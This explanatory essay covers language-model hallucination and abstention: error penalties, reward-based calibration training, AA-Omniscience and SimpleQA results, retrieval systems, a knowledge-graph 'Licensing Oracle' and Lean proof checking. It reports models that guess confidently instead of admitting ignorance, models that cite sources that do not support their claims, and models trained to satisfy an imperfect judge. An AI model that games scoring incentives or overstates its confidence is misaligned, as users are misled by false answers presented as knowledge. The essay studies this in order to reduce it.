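|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
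| o4-mini | Errors cost nothing, so guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Errors cost nothing, so guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many errors.

The incentive account explains why developers might tolerate guessing. It doesn't by itself answer Ackermann and Emanuilov, who could reply that better incentives would only teach a model to abstain on the wrong questions. But the two GPT-5-mini rows amount to a rough version of the first test above. Once told that errors cost nothing, the model answered an extra 61.7% of the questions. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Of the answers it gave without the instruction, 43% were right. If its abstentions had nothing to do with what it knew, the two figures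 should have been similar. (The instruction may also have changed some of the answers it was already giving, so the 9% is approximate.)

### A price for errors

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right should expect to score

$$p - L(1-p)$$

by answering. This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

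so a model that wants the highest score should answer above that confidence and abstain below it. Here is what three levels of confidence are worth under different penalties:

| Penalty L | Answer only above | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

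A test can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving $L/(1+L)$ points for an abstention and zero for an error. With $L = 3$, for example, abstaining earns 0.75.

No single penalty for errors suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. They therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question includes instructions on how errors and abstentions are scored. This removes an ambiguity in benchmarks such as SimpleQA, where a model that abstains may lack the answer, or may have one at 40% confidence and withhold it as if the person asking would act on a mistake.

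### Four models that knew the scoring

To test this, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, both without a scoring rule and with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

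Without a stated rule, the check had these effects. (The shares follow from the published scores, because the score with no penalty minus the score with a penalty of 1 equals the share of errors.)

| Model | Correct, wrong, no answer | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
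| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones. For GPT-5, it cut errors by 30 points and correct answers by 7. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

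Without the check, the models also abstained more as the announced penalty rose, in all comparisons but one. Announcing a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. If abstaining were a habit tied only to the wording of the factual question, the models would not have adjusted in this way, but they could have learned to be more cautious in general when a prompt mentions penalties.

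At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, and at 9 it means fewer than 90%. The models adjusted in the right direction, but not nearly enough. Either they overestimated their chances of being right, or they estimated them soundly but failed to apply the rule, and we can't tell which from the scores.

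Kalai and colleagues tested prompts at default settings and did not train any model to follow such rules. They acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Like semantic entropy, the consistency check cannot catch an error that the model repeats.

### Training a model to hold back

Reinforcement learning can build the penalty into the model. Suppose it declines a question with probability $a$, and is right with probability $p$ when it answers. Its expected reward is

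$$(1-a)\,\bigl[\,p - L(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

Training raises $a$ when the expression in square brackets is negative, that is, when $p < L/(1+L)$, and lowers it when the expression is positive. Under ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, $L = 0$ and the expression is never negative, so training discourages abstention on every question the model has any chance of getting right, including those it nearly always gets wrong.

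The reward depends on whether the model's own answer was right, so it is better training than examples of people admitting ignorance. If a person writes "I don't know" when asked about a medieval treaty, a model that imitates the example learns something about what that person didn't know, but the model may have read about the treaty many times. Training on written examples can also encourage guessing. As Kalai and colleagues mention, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on new information could reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. The critics describe abstention as imitation, which fits training on examples much better than training on rewards.

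A reward can teach the model to abstain correctly only if its hidden states distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Suppose that questions of a certain type all produce nearly the same hidden state, but the model's answers are right 90% of the time for half of them and 10% for the other half. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining earns 0, answering all of them earns −1 on average, so the model learns to decline them all. If its hidden states separate the two halves, it can answer only the first half and earn an average of 0.6 per answer. Training may strengthen a weak distinction, but it needs one to start from. This is probably why Llama learned to refuse most questions about people it could recall nothing about, but few of the questions about familiar people that it got wrong.

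In *TruthRL* (2025), Zhepei Wei and colleagues used a reward of this kind, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They reported 28.9% less hallucination than with ordinary reinforcement learning across four question-answering benchmarks.

Mehul Damani and colleagues took a different approach in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also from 2025. Their models state a confidence $q$ with each answer, and the reward is

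$$c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, claiming complete certainty costs an average of 0.30 points, while stating 0.7 costs only 0.21. No other value of $q$ costs less, so honesty about confidence pays. Accuracy still pays too, because the best achievable reward is $p^2$, which grows with the chance of being right. A developer can then choose the threshold after training, for instance by hiding every answer with a stated confidence below 75%.

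Damani and colleagues improved calibration without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. This transfer matters because a model that had only memorised which topics to avoid could not tell which questions to decline in a new field. However, transfer is usually incomplete. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. This ability partly transferred to new types of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there. A confidence threshold that works on trivia may therefore reject too few or too many answers to medical questions, even if the model still tends to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

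### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, introduced a benchmark for this behaviour in November 2025. Its announcement (Artificial Analysis, 2025) made the same argument as Kalai and colleagues, that scoring should penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports the original results. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but of the questions they didn't answer correctly, they guessed wrongly on 81% and 64% respectively. Only three leading models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

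The version of October 2026 has 3,000 private questions, which models answer once each and without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The results therefore concern what a model can do alone. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

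A rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. It doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false, because this formula leaves out correct answers.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures for three leading models, two from Google and one from Anthropic. The last two columns below are calculated from the others. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is also calculated, using the firm's net score, which is right answers minus wrong answers.

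| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 questions | Withheld or partly right, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | About 65% | 50% | 17 | 17 |

In November, only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But at maximum effort, when Astra didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time rather than saying it didn't know (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). If its accuracy was around 65%, it answered about 21 questions in 100 wrongly.

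A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, so a low rate alone is not impressive. On an earlier version of the test, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Argon's result means more because it also answered nearly half of the questions correctly. Leaving partial answers aside, about 96% of the answers it gave were right. If it had declined questions at random, that figure would match the accuracy it would have had if it had answered every question, and no model in the October results got more than 68% of all questions right. So Argon's abstentions must depend on something closely related to whether it has the answer.

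The exact figure of 4% is less certain. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for the same model on the previous set of questions, with an accuracy of 50%. The new set dropped some questions and revised others, but that may not fully explain the difference. Most models scored slightly lower overall on the new set, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), while Argon's net score rose from 42 to 46.

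Nearly all current language models are transformers that began with next-token training, so those shared features can't explain rates that range from 4% to 59%. Rates also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. A transformer therefore doesn't have to guess when it lacks a fact, but some of the most capable ones still do so more often than not, and more knowledge has not stopped them. The benchmark doesn't identify the signal that makes Argon abstain or the training that taught it to. Comparing its internal states with those of a model that guesses would be much more informative on that point.

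### The price of silence

Argon withheld or only partly answered half of the questions, and it could presumably have got some of them right. Its accuracy on the September questions was 5 points below that of Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 points below that of GPT-6 Astra. Its net score was almost the same as Astra's, 42 against 43, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, giving fewer wrong answers roughly made up for giving fewer correct ones.

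Other penalties give other results. The October figures imply roughly these scores per 100 questions:

| Penalty for an error | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 58 | 65 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 48 |
| 3 | 42 | 44 | 13 |
| 9 | 29 | 16 | −91 |

Opus is the best of the three for someone who can easily check each answer, such as a quiz writer with an encyclopedia. Argon is the best where an undetected mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The comparison assumes each model's behaviour is fixed, but Opus might well decline to answer more often if the prompt stated the penalty.

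Artificial Analysis now also counts abstention in its overall index of model ability, where accuracy on these questions has a weight of 10% and the share of failures that are not wrong answers has a weight of 5%. This looks like a mild incentive, but the second part can outweigh the first. For a model with accuracy $A$ and hallucination rate $r$, one more answer raises the expected index score only if the model's confidence in it exceeds

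$$\frac{1}{3 - 2A - r}$$

For Argon this threshold is 50%. For Opus it is about 83%, because an accurate model has few failures, so each wrong guess is a larger share of them. Opus would therefore gain from withholding its less certain answers. But these questions make up only 15% of the index, and Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks for other abilities to reward abstention too.

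## Adding an outside check: knowledge graphs, retrieval and proof checkers

Training can make a model more cautious, but it can't guarantee that the model's answers are correct. Even Gemini 4 Argon, which withholds many of its answers, is wrong in about 4% of those it gives. A check outside the model could catch some of these errors before a user sees them, and Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that only such a check can eliminate them.

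### How the Licensing Oracle works

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, built a gate of this kind for questions about rivers in the United States. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Colorado River, traverses, Colorado). The system handles a question in six steps:

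1. It fetches the part of the graph around the river in question and adds it to the prompt.
2. A language model writes an answer.
3. A smaller neural network finds the factual claims in the answer, and the system turns each into a triple. "Colorado River is 2334 km long" becomes (Colorado River, length, 2334000), in metres.
4. The system looks up each triple in the graph. If one is missing, the user gets "I don't know".
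5. It tests each triple against seven rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. Breaking a rule also leads to "I don't know".
6. If every triple passes, the user gets the model's answer.

The graph holds 118,047 triples, mostly from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The researchers generated 17,726 questions with answers and compared five conditions:

| Condition | Questions scored | Accuracy |
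|---|---|---|
| No help: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| No help: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| No help: Gemma 3 4B | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on the facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with text retrieval | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

The oracle let no false answers through. All of its abstentions counted as appropriate (an abstention precision of 100%), compared with 56.7% for the Gemma model fine-tuned to abstain.

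If every answer that passed was right, the remaining 10.9% of questions must have ended in "I don't know". Plain retrieval could not abstain, so its remaining 10.5% were wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points for each error, the oracle would score 0.89 per question and plain retrieval 0.58. A gate that replaced these wrong answers, about a tenth of the total, with "I don't know" and lost almost no right answers would be well worth having.

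### What the river experiment shows

The perfect scores follow largely from how the researchers defined them. An abstention counts as appropriate if the graph does not support the claim, which is also when the oracle abstains. If someone replaced every river length in the graph with a random positive number, the oracle would still have perfect abstention precision on questions about length. Its false-answer rate would also stay at zero, because that rate covers only claims the graph does not support.

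What users care about is how often an answer that passes the gate is false. This can happen because the system misread the sentence or because the graph is wrong, so

$$\Pr(\text{false} \mid \text{passed}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{misread} \mid \text{passed}) + \Pr(\text{graph wrong} \mid \text{passed})$$

The experiment measured neither term. The evaluation assumed perfect claim extraction, although a transformer extracts the claims. If it dropped the "not" from "The Colorado River is not 2,334 km long", the false sentence would pass. A language model also supplied about 15% of the graph's attributes, mainly alternative names and missing measurements. If that model guessed a river's discharge wrongly, the oracle would block the right figure and pass the wrong one. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge both problems.

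The numbers are also shaky. Each condition had only one run, and the number of questions varies without explanation. Plain retrieval was scored on more questions than the dataset contains, and a later comparison reports the oracle's 89.1% as a score on 1,997 river questions instead of 16,626. The oracle rejected only half of the claims that broke a rule, although the published procedure should reject them all.

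A second test, with 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, gave almost the same results. It also shows how much depends on the rules. One suggested rule is that a philosopher's lifespan must overlap with that of anyone who influenced him. This would block the false claim that Galileo taught Aristotle, but also the true one that Aristotle influenced Thomas Aquinas, who lived some 1,500 years later.

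### From one small model to all transformers

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov treat these results as evidence that no transformer can learn to abstain reliably. They tested trained abstention on a single model with 4 billion parameters and one training recipe, which replaced the model's wrong answers with "I don't know" in the training examples. They did not try rewarding the model according to whether its own answers were right.

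The fine-tuning also seems to have gone wrong. The researchers trained Gemma on the whole dataset and then tested it on nearly all the same questions, yet its accuracy fell by half. A remark in the paper implies that each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. A model that scores far below that on questions it was trained on was probably trained or scored incorrectly, and it is a poor test of what transformers can learn.

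The abstention precision of 56.7% is not close to chance, although the paper describes it that way. A model that abstains at random has an abstention precision equal to the share of questions on which it should abstain. If it should abstain on every question it would get wrong, random abstention by a model with 8.5% accuracy would score 91.5%. If it should abstain only on questions that the graph cannot answer, random abstention might score close to zero, since the questions came from the same data as the graph. The published figure could therefore be much worse than chance or much better.

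Even a sound experiment on one small model could show only that this model failed. A single success refutes the general claim, and Gemini 4 Argon's abstentions are clearly related to which facts it has learned. The weaker claim, that training alone cannot guarantee zero errors, is still plausible. OpenAI's researchers would probably agree, since their example of a system that never hallucinates relies on a database and a calculator.

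### Retrieval changes the text being continued

Plain retrieval accounts for most of the improvement in the river experiment. With documents in the prompt, the model computes not $q(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$ but

$$q(\text{answer} \mid \text{documents}, \text{question})$$

If a retrieved document gives this morning's water level at Vienna, the most coherent continuation is also the true one. A system that only extends text coherently can therefore be accurate when it extends accurate text.

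*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) measured the effect on 1,000 short factual questions, each asked three times. Three commercial retrieval systems received the same 1,000 documents, one collected for each question. For 18 questions, the document did not contain the answer, so a system meant to answer only from its documents should decline.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
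|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 55% | 16.0% | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, also with GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 2% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 3% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 2% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

Retrieval cut the share of wrong answers from more than half to 2–3%. But Gemini almost never declined to answer, even though its prompt explained how to. On the 18 questions without a supporting document, it answered 53 times out of 54, and 33 of those answers were right because the model had learned the fact in training. A company using such a system on its private files could not count on that, since the model was not trained on them.

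The comparison has some weaknesses. It used only 18 questions, and CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and his co-authors. The Gemini system also ran a smaller model with minimal reasoning. Nearly every question had one suitable document, which makes retrieval easier than usual.

When retrieval goes wrong, the retrieved text is often on the right topic but lacks the fact needed to answer the question. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much a company raised in December 2018, where the retrieved text covers 2018 but not fundraising. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models abstained less with retrieval, and often made up an answer when the retrieved text was insufficient.

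A document can also be false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the right answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, then mixed that passage with four that did not contain the answer. The small models were supposed to abstain, but as the title indicates, instructing them to do so did not work. Abstaining is hard here because nothing else in the prompt contradicts the altered passage, so only a model that already remembered the fact could notice the change.

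Longer answers are harder still. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, held three-turn conversations with models about law, research, medicine and coding. Outside coding, the models had to cite a source for each claim, and a judging system opened the sources to check them. Web search reduced the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%. On research questions, the researchers separated wrong references from claims that the cited source did not support:

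| Model | Wrong reference | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues suggest that titles recur across the web while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. The models also could not open PDF files from the links they found, so some of these errors reflect poor tools. These models date from late 2025, so newer systems may do better. Search did not help everywhere, and on coding questions the rate for Opus rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

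### Proofs that a computer can check

A knowledge graph can confirm only facts that someone has entered, whereas a proof checker can confirm a theorem that nobody has proved before, because it checks the reasoning that leads to the conclusion. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

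A proof checker rejects a statement that lacks a valid derivation, even if the statement is plausible or true. Suppose a proof has established that every even number greater than 2 is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. The checker will accept the conclusion that 14 is composite. It will reject the same argument for 15, which is also composite, because the argument applies only to even numbers. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel does this checking, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

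On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and these determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

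- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had reproduced the result.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs of their own reliability.

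Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check of all 175,187 files found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so a model could have asserted it by repeating what it had read. However, the training data contained no proof. If a language model could only fill gaps in its data with plausible detail, the checkers would have rejected the result, because a single invalid step would have been enough to fail it. A model that began with next-token training can therefore help to produce a long and true text that goes well beyond its corpus.

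This doesn't conflict with the theorems about birthdays, because a proof follows from axioms and earlier results that a model can learn.

The result also does not show what a model can do alone. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he set the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler problem. He writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end, for example by suggesting the length of a crucial chain of constructions.

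Nor does success with a checker show that a model's unchecked answers are reliable. If each independent attempt at a proof is valid with probability $p$, the chance of at least one valid proof in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a probability $p = 0.001$ of being valid, the chance of at least one valid attempt in 5,000 is 99.3%. A checker can pick out a valid attempt, but someone who trusted a single attempt without checking would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

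### What a proof checker leaves to people

Xu objects that a second model trained to catch errors must also generalise. This objection does not apply to a proof checker, which follows fixed rules, though a checker can still have bugs. Breitner reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that there was a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. This led him to write one of the two checkers that have a formal proof of reliability.

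A more common problem is that the code may prove something other than what readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n \ge 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The same post examines a large release of mathematics by OpenAI and finds that, of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but the code proves a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader told only that the paper came with Lean code could easily believe that a computer had checked the whole result.

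The Licensing Oracle has the same difficulty when it turns a sentence into a triple. In both cases the check applies to a formal statement, and something else has to ensure that this statement means the same as the ordinary sentence. Mathematicians had already done that work for the Riemann hypothesis, but doing it for every sentence in an ordinary conversation would be much harder.

### Why most facts have no such checker

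We can prove a theorem with logic alone, but most facts depend on how the world happens to be, so checking them requires an observation or a record of one.

| Claim | What could check it | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 48,317 + 26,054 = 74,371 | A calculator | The rules of arithmetic |
| The Riemann hypothesis | A proof checker | Axioms and a correct formal statement |
| The Danube is about 2,850 kilometres long | A database | An earlier measurement and a correct entry |
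| The water level at Vienna this morning | A gauge | A current reading |
| A private person's birthday | A civil register | Access to the record |

A database, like an encyclopedia and unlike Lean, can confirm only that a claim matches an entry, and the entry may be false or out of date. A claim can also be true even if the database has no entry for it. The river oracle, for example, checks only single triples. If the graph held the lengths of two rivers but no triple stating which is longer, the oracle would block a correct comparison that follows from those lengths.

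Ackermann and Emanuilov object that a transformer receives the same weak signal for missing and contradictory information. Their oracle also gives users the same reply in both cases, although it can log which test failed. Its real advantage is its explicit list of what it can confirm. For the many true statements that are not on any list, a system must either give no answer or rely on the model's own judgement.

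### Checked results as a training signal

A proof checker can also improve the model itself if post-training rewards the model whenever the checker accepts its proof. If such training raised the chance of a valid proof per attempt from 0.001 to 0.1, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one valid proof would fall from about 4,600 to 44. A single attempt would also be 100 times as likely to be valid, even when nobody ran the checker.

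After the Riemann proof, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, that the methods behind it should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The river graph could provide such a test. Developers could reward a model for answers that match the graph and for abstaining when its answer would not match. Ackermann and Emanuilov mention that their oracle could be combined with better training objectives, but did not test this.

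Training a model on a faulty check would also teach it the check's errors, including any wrong measurements in the graph. Checking open-ended answers often requires judgement. Two people who assessed the same claims for Fan and colleagues agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported a claim, and the automated judge agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time. A model trained to satisfy that judge would sometimes be rewarded for a claim that its source does not support.
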